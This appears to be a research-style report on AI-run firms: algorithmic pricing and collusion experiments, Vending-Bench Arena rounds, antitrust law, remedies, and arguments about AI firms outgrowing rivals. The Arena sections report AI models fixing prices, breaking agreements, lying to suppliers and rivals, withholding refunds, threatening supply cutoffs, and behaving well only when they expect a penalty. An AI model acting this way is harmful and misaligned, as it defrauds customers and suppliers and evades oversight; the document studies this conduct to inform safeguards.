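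Gemini kept prices high but gained less from it than any other model except GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Charging six cents less gave DeepSeek a much larger share of the extra profit. An AI chief executive whose owner judged it against its rivals would have a reason to stop keeping prices high, and prices might then fall across the market.

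### Punishment or habit

High prices alone do not show that firms would punish a price cut. To test for this, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, paused a simulated market, copied it, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. Both versions then continued with the same random numbers, so any difference in the rival's behaviour came almost entirely from the cut.

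When one firm cuts its price, a rival may cut its own simply because a lower price is now the most profitable. In the market Tran and Yu studied, a rival responding for this reason would match about 29% to 44% of the first firm's cut. They therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the first firm's cut was unprofitable. Q-learning programs met both conditions, since they responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the first firm's and the first firm lost money.

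Of nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Some of the other models charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should not have mattered, six of seven sellers' prices shifted relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. These sellers had probably settled on numbers that looked reasonable.

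Training can produce either kind of behaviour. Tran and Yu trained small models by rewarding them for profit, each against a different rival:

- Models that trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed amount to their costs and ignored their rival's price.
- Models that trained against a rival that always copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but never to punish.
- Models that trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts.

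Tran and Yu then paired some of these models with their own copies. The models that had faced the copying rival and the best of those that had faced the cheating rival all charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one model in a pair cut its price by 10%, those that had faced the copying rival did not respond, so the cut raised the cheater's profit. The best of those that had faced the cheating rival matched the cut, which lowered the cheater's profit. Even then, cuts of up to 5% still raised profit, and only four of nine training runs produced a pair that made the 10% cut unprofitable. No language model learned by itself to start the costly price war that would have deterred the cheating rival.

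Expecting punishment for a price cut can lead an AI seller to keep its price high, even when rivals would not punish it. When Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer rewound some of their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude sellers often used the language of cooperation in their notes, but after round 30 they responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five.

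High prices that rest on habit or unfounded fear should be easier to break, because a new firm that tried a lower price would keep its extra customers and have no reason to raise its price again. The present habits may not last, because a more capable AI chief executive would be more likely to discover that undercutting is safe, but it might also be better at punishing rivals that undercut it. GPT-5.2 was the only proprietary model among the nine that Tran and Yu tested, and they did not include frontier models from other developers, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would behave.

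### If most firms rent the same model

A few AI developers supply the strongest models, so many competing firms may end up using the same one. *Position* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, asks whether decisions can be independent when rival firms delegate them to the same agent. Copies of a model can coordinate without trying to. In all 20 of Lee's runs, four Gemini sellers began at 3.00 because each made the same first guess. In four of those runs they stayed there, at a price so high that each earned less than half of the competitive profit.

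The effect on customers would depend on which model became popular. In Lee's market, four DeepSeek sellers left customers with most of the benefits of competition, while four Gemini sellers left them worse off than a cartel would have. One developer's training choices could therefore affect prices in thousands of otherwise unrelated markets, and an update to the model could change all those prices at once.

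Copies of the same model may also enforce a high price that nobody planned. Tran and Yu trained their matching models only to cope with a cheating rival, but some of them punished price cuts when they faced a copy of themselves. Two competitors could end up in this situation if they bought the same pricing agent. A developer that tested its agent only against other companies' software would miss this behavior.

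Sharing a model matters less if firms use it differently, as Bichler and colleagues' full-record and summary sellers did. But many small businesses would probably buy a ready-made pricing agent that includes instructions, memory and data feeds. Their systems would then be alike in almost every way that mattered in these experiments. Their owners might also all ask for long-run profit, which would remove the differences in patience that lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

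### Remedies that researchers have tested

The easiest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but the results vary widely. With GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that this instruction cut the price charged by two patient sellers from $2.31 to $1.04. That is close to cost, so firms with substantial overheads would not survive at that price. Garra's warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. In *Position*, DeepSeek-R1 sellers kept prices high even when explicitly told not to collude. Lee describes another experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a written ban failed but outside enforcement worked. An owner who profits from high prices also has little reason to include the instruction.

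Changing the agents' incentives worked more consistently. Garra subtracted from each firm's profit the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging, and prices fell almost to the competitive level. In the two-firm example at the start of this section, each firm at $5.50 sells 4.5 units for $1.50 more than the competitive price, so it overcharges customers by $6.75 a month. If it had a 20% chance of being caught and having to pay three times that amount, it would expect to lose $4.05, more than the $2.25 it gains from the high price. With a 10% chance, it would expect to lose only $2.03, so it would still profit from the high price.

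In the simulation, Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly. A real regulator does not know how many customers a firm would gain at a lower price, so it can only estimate the overcharge. Deshpande and Jacobson's remedy has the same difficulty. They required a few of the largest firms to choose whatever quantity was most profitable given their rivals' latest output. That restored competitive prices for the whole market, but someone would have to check that each firm had chosen the most profitable quantity.

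Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the largest effect in Garra's tests. It pushed the other two sellers' prices below the competitive level for that market. No real company would price at random for long, but ordinary entrants might disrupt high prices in a similar way. They would have less effect if they used the same pricing agent as the incumbents.

Restricting information is another option, since sellers in several experiments charged less when they could not see each other's past prices. This is difficult in markets such as online retail, where customers also need to see prices. Lee and Park found across nine models that reading the agents' written reasons is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

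*Position* proposes that AI agents should have to pass a test of their behaviour in simulated markets before they set real prices. Its evidence that developers can steer agents towards competitive prices is preliminary. In response to the objection that laboratory markets are too simple, the paper argues that stable competitors and predictable demand could make collusion easier in real markets. But real firms decide more than prices. The firms in CEO Arena did too, and most of them lost money, which is hard to reconcile with successful collusion.

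Such a certificate would have limited use if it covered only the model. Bichler and colleagues got high or low prices depending on what the seller could see, and Lee found that a model's behaviour among its own copies did not predict what happened in mixed markets. Examiners would have to test the complete pricing system, including its instructions and data, against several kinds of rival, and repeat the test when the developer updated the model.

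## Deals, cartels and betrayal between AI-run firms

The sellers in most of those pricing experiments could see each other's prices but not discuss them. When AI chief executives can write to one another, they can agree on a price, and several of the strongest models of 2026 did. Some of these agreements failed almost immediately because one party undercut the others.

### How Vending-Bench Arena works

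Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' year-long vending simulation in which several agents each run a machine at the same location. According to TechFeed, the agents can email each other, trade goods and send each other money. They may cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately.

Andon Labs tells the agents that only their final bank balance counts. When it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also told them that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year. This detail comes from *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about that model.

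In the July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran vending machines on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that each agent used a human name. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which model used which name. They could also write to "management", which answered every report by saying that it might or might not act, but never acted.

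The agents in Arena have a strong reason to collude. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so a machine that charges slightly more than its neighbours may sell very little. But nobody will enforce an agreement to keep prices up.

### What each model did

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in an early round. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told another player that it was already coordinating prices with a third. The proposed prices were $2.50 for soda, chips and candy, and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 also misled its rivals by sending them to expensive suppliers, Futurism reports. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sold goods to GPT-5.2 at markups of 22% to 75%.

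GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 in Arena while treating customers and suppliers much better. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, but GPT-5.5 paid them all and Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers, whereas GPT-5.5 quoted real prices. Despite its honesty with suppliers, GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels.

Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier Claude models, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no sign of the other deceptive tactics those models used. In one case, Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against firms that charged less than the agreed price.

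Opus 4.8 made less money than Opus 4.7, but its better conduct probably explains little of the difference. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and left its machine mostly empty for long periods.

Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, yet it finished behind both. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices, but this time GPT-5.5 never did.

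In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. That explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

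The table shows the later Arena rounds.

| Round in 2026 | Result | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 joined some |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed them |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

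Some news reports named the wrong winner for July. Vending Times (2026), for example, reported that Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182. That was its score in Vending-Bench 2, where a firm has no rivals. In the shared market, GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly beat it. Opus 5's balance was about 37% lower there than when it ran alone, and Sol's was about 23% lower.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the July round, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It may have broken more partly because it made more agreements. Over six games, Opus 5 also paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won.

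In September, all three models avoided collusion. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered price agreements about thirty times and rejected them all. All three models still deceived suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals. A model's refusal to join a cartel is therefore weak evidence that its promises are reliable.

The September firms also made more money, with average balances that add up to about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 in July. This shows that AI-run firms can earn a good return in this market without fixing prices. The higher total doesn't establish that cartels reduce profits, because the newer models may simply have been better at buying and selling.

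### One cent below the agreed price

One July episode shows how easily an agreement can fail. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

To see why this was tempting, suppose that customers buy 30 bottles a day, always choose the cheapest machine, and divide equally when prices are the same. The daily profits would be:

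| Prices | Sol | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.50 | $0 | $0 |

Sol gains $12.70 on the first day. If its rivals match its price the next day, Sol earns only 10 cents a day less than under the agreement. Those losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain.

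A price war would be a much stronger deterrent. If the rivals cut their prices to $1.50, Sol would lose its first-day gain within two days. With daily pricing, a patient firm would not cheat if it expected the price war to last. But the rivals would also give up their own profits, so Sol might reasonably doubt that they would start one.

The simulation's fixed end date weakens the threat further. Nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day, so every firm has a reason to undercut the others then. Firms that expect this have little reason to keep their promises the day before, and the same argument extends back to the beginning of the year. Real companies seldom know when competition will end, although a firm close to bankruptcy may have a good idea.

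In the July game, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it accused Sol of manipulation. But Сизов recounts that Opus 5 told Sol it would not report the price cut, because it considered the cut competitive and not fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched Sol's price of $2.14, and no price war followed. Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

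Customers had gained very little from the betrayal at that point. They were still paying $2.14, which was 43% more than the drinks cost the firms. The failed agreement had given all three firms a starting price, and each could now stay near it without making another promise. Counting broken agreements therefore does not show how competitive a market is.

### Control over a rival's supplies

An AI-run firm can also influence a rival's prices by becoming its supplier. An early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to stop deliveries unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 planned a similar arrangement to "control the supply chain". In July, Opus 5 tried to become its rivals' wholesaler and make supplies depend on the prices they charged.

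Supplying a rival differs from price-fixing because the dominant firm doesn't have to trust the rival. Suppose firm A buys drinks for $1.00 and sells them to firm B for $1.50, and both charge customers $2.15. If B cuts its price to $2.14 and takes one of A's customers, A loses a retail profit of $1.15 but still makes 50 cents on the wholesale sale. If B also depends on A for its next delivery, A can stop the price cut by withholding the delivery and leaving B's machine empty.

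A needs only a rival that cannot easily buy elsewhere, while a cartel needs every important competitor to cooperate. If another wholesaler offers B the same drinks for $1.60, A's threat becomes much weaker, because B can replace A's drinks for an extra 10 cents a bottle. Arena agents can search for new suppliers, so this strategy should work best against firms that are bad at buying. Opus 4.6's advice to use expensive suppliers could have made its rivals more dependent in the same way.

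The danger may therefore grow when firms differ greatly in ability. Equally able firms may find it easier to agree on a price, but a stronger firm can offer a struggling one supplies it badly needs. The offer may help both firms at first but let the stronger one control competition later.

Andon Labs tested an early version of Mythos Preview because Anthropic could not give it the final one. Anthropic's own tests suggested that the final version behaved better, so the early version's conduct is uncertain evidence of how the final one would behave.

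### Instructions, simulations and messages

The instruction to maximise money probably encouraged some of this behaviour. Anthropic pointed to phrases such as "do what it takes to maximize profits", though it was not certain how much the wording had contributed. It warned developers to be careful about telling Opus 4.6 to focus on one narrow measure of success.

Petersson of Andon Labs argued in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that an ordinary business goal can make misconduct attractive even if nobody asks for it. Tax fraud, for example, leaves a person with more money if they get away with it. A human chief executive faces the same temptation but may also fear prison or feel ashamed, and Arena's score includes neither of these deterrents.

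Still, the profit goal cannot explain why models behaved so differently, so training and the details of the business evidently matter too. GPT-5.5 paid all its refunds while Opus 4.7 paid none, and Opus 5.5 rejected the kind of agreement that Opus 5 repeatedly made. In CoffeeBench, the supply-chain simulation described earlier, none of the tested roasters wrote to its direct rival while its goal was profit.

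Many of the agents also suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were not real. Opus 4.8 sometimes treated price coordination as a permitted strategy in a game, and at other times declined to coordinate because the simulation might penalize it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had instead given ethical reasons for refusing. An agent that behaves well only because it expects a penalty may stop if its owner removes the penalty.

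Awareness of the simulation is also an incomplete explanation. Fable 5 refused when Andon Labs tried to make it commit insurance fraud, although the victims would have been just as imaginary. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily others could detect an offence. A false insurance claim is easier to identify than price-fixing, which can look like ordinary business.

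The models colluded despite recognising the legal problem. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law, then moved towards similar agreements anyway. Teaching an AI chief executive the law is not enough to prevent collusion if it tries to work around the law.

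Andon Labs' real-money contest offers little evidence about cartels, because its firms sell things too different for them to fix prices together. Its early businesses include one called Same Day Funeral Programs and another called Santa Picked Up.

Arena agents normally have email, so the Arena results do not isolate the effect of communication. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues tested that effect in their double auctions by letting sellers message each other privately in some runs. The sellers colluded more when they could talk, which fits the theory that messages help firms choose a common price and reassure each other that they will keep to it.

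Agrawal, Teo and colleagues also varied whether an authority figure urged the selling agents to improve their results and whether somebody was monitoring them. Both affected how much the agents colluded. An owner who demands better results by Friday might therefore influence an AI chief executive's conduct without mentioning prices.

### What competition law prohibits

In the United States, the main law against cartels is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the price was unreasonable or that the cartel succeeded. If the firms had been real, the agreement on $2.15 would have been an offence even though Sol broke it immediately.

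The same rule generally applies when competitors divide up customers or products. This covers more of the conduct in Arena, where Opus 4.8 made agreements to divide the market and Opus 5 proposed that rivals split products. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, or more in some cases, and individuals can face up to ten years in prison. Overcharged customers can also sue for three times their losses.

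Prices that move together are not illegal by themselves. If one shop raises its price and another independently follows, customers pay more, but the shops have made no agreement. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case close to the boundary between following and agreeing. Fable 5 wrote that it would not enter "any agreement to fix prices", while privately reasoning in favour of matching its rivals' higher prices. Between real firms, such a refusal could help show that they set their later prices independently.

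The table shows how US federal law would usually treat four kinds of conduct if real firms did the same.

| Conduct | Example in Arena | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a price | Sol's price floor of $2.15 | Illegal, even if a party breaks the agreement |
| Inviting a rival to fix prices | An invitation that GPT-5.5 did not accept | No Section 1 agreement, but regulators may still act |
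| Independently matching a rival | Fable 5's private plan | Legal |
| Supplying a rival only if it charges a certain price | Mythos Preview's threat | Often depends on the effect on competition |

European Union law goes somewhat further by prohibiting "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so competitors can break the law by exchanging information that lets them cooperate in practice instead of competing. Independently matching a rival's prices is legal there too. Most of the silent sellers in the previous section would therefore be difficult to prosecute in either place, even when their prices approached those of a cartel.

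An agreement to fix prices is illegal even if software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers through pricing software. People had made that agreement themselves. If two AI chief executives agreed to fix prices without telling their owners, customers would probably argue that each AI had acted for its firm. A criminal case would be harder, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent.

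AI-run firms may leave better evidence of collusion than firms run by people. An agent's emails, notes and stored reasoning can show who proposed a price and why the others followed it. Fable 5's remark about "plausible deniability", for example, would be damaging in court. But investigators could lose this advantage if firms delete the records or agents learn to coordinate without putting their plans into words.

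The law also makes cartels less stable. Courts will not enforce a price-fixing contract, so a company in Sol's position could not recover money from a rival that broke the agreement. The US Justice Department offers leniency to the first company that reports a cartel and meets its conditions, so every member has a reason to confess first. Arena offers no such incentive, since management ignores every report and gives no reward for making one.

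### When rivals use the same pricing software

Firms may not need to write to each other to coordinate prices if they all send information to the same software company. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords shared confidential information about rents and leases through the software, which used it in its recommendations to each of them.

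The department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and it may train its models on such data only when they are at least 12 months old. RealPage also agreed to change features that limited price cuts or brought competitors' prices closer together. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

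Sharing a supplier is not always illegal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The customers who sued did not argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other to use it, or that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The court found that several hotels separately licensing the same product was not enough, on its own, to restrain competition.

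Suppose three neighbouring cafés rent an AI chief executive from the same developer. If each copy uses only its own café's accounts and public prices, the arrangement looks more like the hotel case. If the developer combines the cafés' private sales figures to recommend prices to all three, it looks more like the allegations against RealPage. The owners might not know whether the developer combines their figures.

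State legislatures have begun to regulate this kind of software. In 2025, New York passed a law prohibiting landlords from using software to coordinate rents with their competitors. It applies when a landlord acts knowingly or with reckless disregard, so deliberate ignorance about how the software works may not be a defence. The law covers only housing, so it would not affect vending machines or cafés.

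A California law that took effect in January 2026 restricts the use of common pricing algorithms in most industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. Firms may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit, because customers do not have to rule out in their initial complaint that the firms acted independently.

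Lee's four Gemini sellers all opened at the same high price without any agreement or competitor data. Even California's law would probably miss this, because it is aimed at shared information or coercion. A broader law could prohibit harmful prices however firms reached them, but regulators would then have to distinguish harmful prices from those that were high because costs had risen or the product was unusually good.

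### Public rules with penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) tested whether enforcement could control AI-run firms better than written instructions alone. The firms chose how much to produce in a simulated market, where each could raise prices by producing less. The study compared a market with no special rules, one in which the agents received a written ban on collusion, and one with public rules and automatic penalties.

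The third market used what the paper calls a governance graph, a public set of rules that lists each status a firm can have, the evidence that changes that status, and the consequences. A firm might move from good standing to a warning, then to a fine, and return to good standing if it behaved well. A separate program looks for evidence of coordination, applies the rules, and keeps a record that the firms cannot alter, so an auditor can check each decision.

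The researchers ran each version of the market 90 times, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) without special rules and in five (5.6%) with the governance graph. The average severity score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

This result fits Opus 4.8's behaviour in Andon Labs' simulations, where it sometimes refused to collude because it thought somebody might punish it. The result also suggests that agents in Arena might behave very differently if management investigated reports and imposed fines. A penalty changes what an agent can expect to earn, so it can work even on an agent that puts money ahead of its instructions.

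Enforcement was easier in the simulation than it would be in a real market. The enforcement program could observe the firms' output continuously, and the penalties took effect at once. A real competition authority may need years to collect evidence, and it could harm innocent firms by mistake. If it fined firms whenever their prices moved together, it could punish two cafés for responding to the same rise in the price of coffee.

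Companies could adopt a weaker version without waiting for a new law. An owner could block messages to competitors about prices, keep records of the other messages, and have a person or a separate system review them. The owner would need a rule about communication itself, because agreeing to a cartel costs nothing and a spending limit would not prevent it. The rule would need exceptions for legitimate trades, such as buying spare stock from a neighbouring shop, but an agent like Mythos Preview could use those exceptions to start making a competitor dependent on it.

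## How one AI-run firm could outgrow the rest

A firm that serves almost a whole market can charge high prices without a cartel. In Agent Bazaar, the last surviving seller reached that position because its rivals went bankrupt. A firm could also reach it by outgrowing its rivals. Some writers and economists expect AI to make this easier, while others expect AI to favour small firms.

### Copying workers, managers and whole firms

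In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for very large AI-run firms. He imagines a company in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's. He assumes AI will be able to do nearly anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right.

The argument begins with copying. A company that wants a hundred excellent engineers has to find them, hire them and teach them how it works. If its best engineer is an AI system, it can run a hundred copies for the price of the computing. Large firms gain the most, because they spread the cost of training over more copies. Suppose that training an AI expert in insurance claims costs $50 million. The training costs $500,000 per copy for a firm that runs 100 copies, and $500 per copy for a firm that runs 100,000. A firm could also copy a whole team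 that had worked well together.

The copies can then pool what they learn. If 1,000 shops each try a different window display for a week, a central model can learn from 1,000 weeks of trading. A rival with one shop would need about 19 years to collect as much experience.

A central AI executive could also take in far more of a large company than a human chief executive, who knows it mainly through summaries and meetings. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that reviews every change to the company's code, answers every customer, and replaces Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. He thinks running such a system would be worth $100 billion a year to Google.

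Small firms could not justify nearly as much analysis as large ones. If a study costs $1 million and raises profit by 1%, a company with $1 billion in annual profit gains $10 million. A company with $10 million in annual profit gains only $100,000, so it would lose money on the same study.

The last step in Patel's argument is that AI-run firms could copy themselves. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies have not cloned themselves and taken over every industry. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. The workers, routines and memory of an AI-only firm would all be files, so a firm that succeeded in one market could start a near-identical one in another.

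Copying is the best-supported part of this argument, since AI developers already run many copies of each model at once. Pooling experience is harder. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the problems that arise when agents pass work to each other: the handoff takes computing and time, summaries leave out details, meanings drift, and the result has to be checked. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because future copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing messages. But he adds in a footnote that firms might want to keep short messages, because writing them forces the sender to work out what matters.

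Patel also argues that copies would have no reason to put their own interests ahead of the company's. That may be true, but they could still work together badly. The coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment were copies of one model with no careers or bonuses to protect, and they still left problems for one another to solve.

It is also unclear how much a firm would gain by spending heavily to run its AI executive. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra cost far more to run than GPT-6 Sol but earned only slightly more. A single vending machine leaves little to analyse, though, and a company like Google might gain much more from extra thought.

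### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist at all, when people could buy every service they need from one another. He answered that using a market costs money, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the work. A firm avoids some of these costs by directing its own workers, but managing them also costs money and gets harder as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until managing one more activity costs as much as arranging for somebody else to do it.

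Suppose that a firm pays $1,000 a month to manage its first activity, $2,000 to manage its second, and so on. Finding and supervising an outside supplier costs $20,000 a month for any activity. The firm keeps 20 activities inside and buys the rest. AI could change both costs:

| Effect of AI | Managing activity number n | Using an outside supplier | Activities kept inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 × n | $20,000 | 20 |
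| Halves both costs | $500 × n | $10,000 | 20 |
| Cuts management by 80%, outside costs by 50% | $200 × n | $10,000 | 50 |
| Cuts management by 50%, outside costs by 80% | $500 × n | $4,000 | 8 |

In the last three rows, AI lowers every cost, but the firm may stay the same size, more than double, or shrink by more than half, depending on which cost falls faster.

Patel expects the cost of management to fall faster, because an AI system communicates most efficiently with exact copies of itself. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that many obstacles to large firms seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly, cannot put everything they know into words, and may avoid work when nobody is watching. AI agents may not share these limits.

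The change could also be sudden. Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model in which firms can merge or split as the cost of combining different skills changes. When that cost falls and industries begin to need similar skills, the economy abruptly shifts from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. If real economies behave this way, a long period with little change would not mean that a sudden shift is unlikely.

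Such giants would not necessarily dominate any single market. If 100 markets each had five equal firms, there would be 500 firms in total. If five conglomerates replaced them and each took a fifth of every market, the HHI in each market would still be 2,000. The economy would have 495 fewer independent firms, but customers in each market would still have five sellers to choose from.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, emphasise the other cost, that of buying from outside suppliers. AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that suppliers keep to them, all very cheaply, so firms might buy in work that they now do themselves. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this idea to companies that sell complete AI packages for fields such as accounting and law. Customers have bought these packages largely because connecting separate tools was slow and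 expensive. If an agent can connect the tools cheaply, customers will pay less for the package and more for the parts that remain hard to assemble.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, explain how the saving could grow with the number of suppliers. If 20 software services all connect to one another directly, somebody has to maintain 190 connections, compared with only 20 if each service connects to a shared standard. Small specialists could then work together as smoothly as the departments of a large company, as long as checking their combined work doesn't become too expensive.

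Klein and Wieczorek predict smaller firms only in some industries, mainly those where knowledge changes quickly and customers can switch systems easily. They think industries with stable knowledge, expensive equipment or strong network effects may consolidate instead. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in business.

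A firm may keep some work in-house even when outside suppliers are cheap because, as *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes, it may have to defend an AI system's output as its own action. A bank could buy loan decisions from an outside agent for a few cents each, but it would still have to explain a refusal to the customer and the regulator. If the supplier can't show how it reached a decision, the bank may prefer to make these decisions itself.

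Firms might shrink before they grow. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models firms in which workers handle routine problems and pass hard ones to experts. In the model, basic AI leads to smaller firms and advanced AI to larger ones. A wave of tiny AI-assisted companies in the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against Patel, who is writing about far more capable systems. But the model includes people, so it may not describe AI-only firms well.

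### Who should decide, the shop or the head office

A large firm has to decide how much to leave to its local managers. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot, such as a shopkeeper's sense of what the neighbourhood likes. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this objection by turning more local knowledge into data that a head office can collect, and by letting the head office process much more data at once.

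They express the second effect in a formula. Suppose that a company has N local managers and that its head office can keep track of K of their shops. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when the head office coordinates the shops. Let α be the share of a manager's usual contribution that they could still make without the head office. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to create more value than local ownership when:

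λ > (N / K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)]

In a chain of 20 cafés where α is 0.5, if the head office can follow only five cafés, central ownership is sure to win only when coordination makes each manager's effort more than 6.2 times as valuable. If AI lets the head office follow all 20, that threshold falls to about 1.55 times. Central ownership may also win below these thresholds.

Centralisation of this kind began long before language models. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of US retail rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. Across US industries, firms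 that invested more in information technology grew larger, more in sales than in staff.

This is the best real-world evidence that cheaper information processing can favour large firms, but it is indirect evidence about AI-run firms because people managed all of these companies. Retail also changed in many other ways over those fifty years, and successful firms may buy more computers because they are growing.

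Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also spread knowledge from the head office to local businesses. In many franchises, the head office knows the most about marketing and supply chains, while local managers follow a manual. A café owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and plan stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb points to Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which give small sellers tools that were once available only to large companies, although the sellers still make their own business decisions.

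Both sides can use the same argument about the number of connections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a head office needs only one link to each local manager, instead of links between every pair of managers. Klein and Wieczorek make much the same point about a shared standard. Either hub makes coordination easier, and the size of firms depends on whether one company owns everything connected to the hub or many independent companies can use it. A marketplace could fall between the two, with thousands of independent sellers who all depend on one platform.

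### Ten years at different growth rates

Even a moderate difference in growth can leave one firm with most of a market. Suppose two AI-run firms start with sales of $1 million each, and one grows by 100% a year and the other by 150%. After ten years, the slower firm's sales have multiplied by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about $1.0 billion, and the faster firm's by 2.5¹⁰ ≈ 9,537, to about $9.5 billion.

The slower firm's share has fallen from 50% to about 10%, and the faster firm has the other 90%. The HHI has risen from 5,000 to about 8,250. The slower firm has still done very well by any ordinary standard, so its owner might not think anything was wrong.

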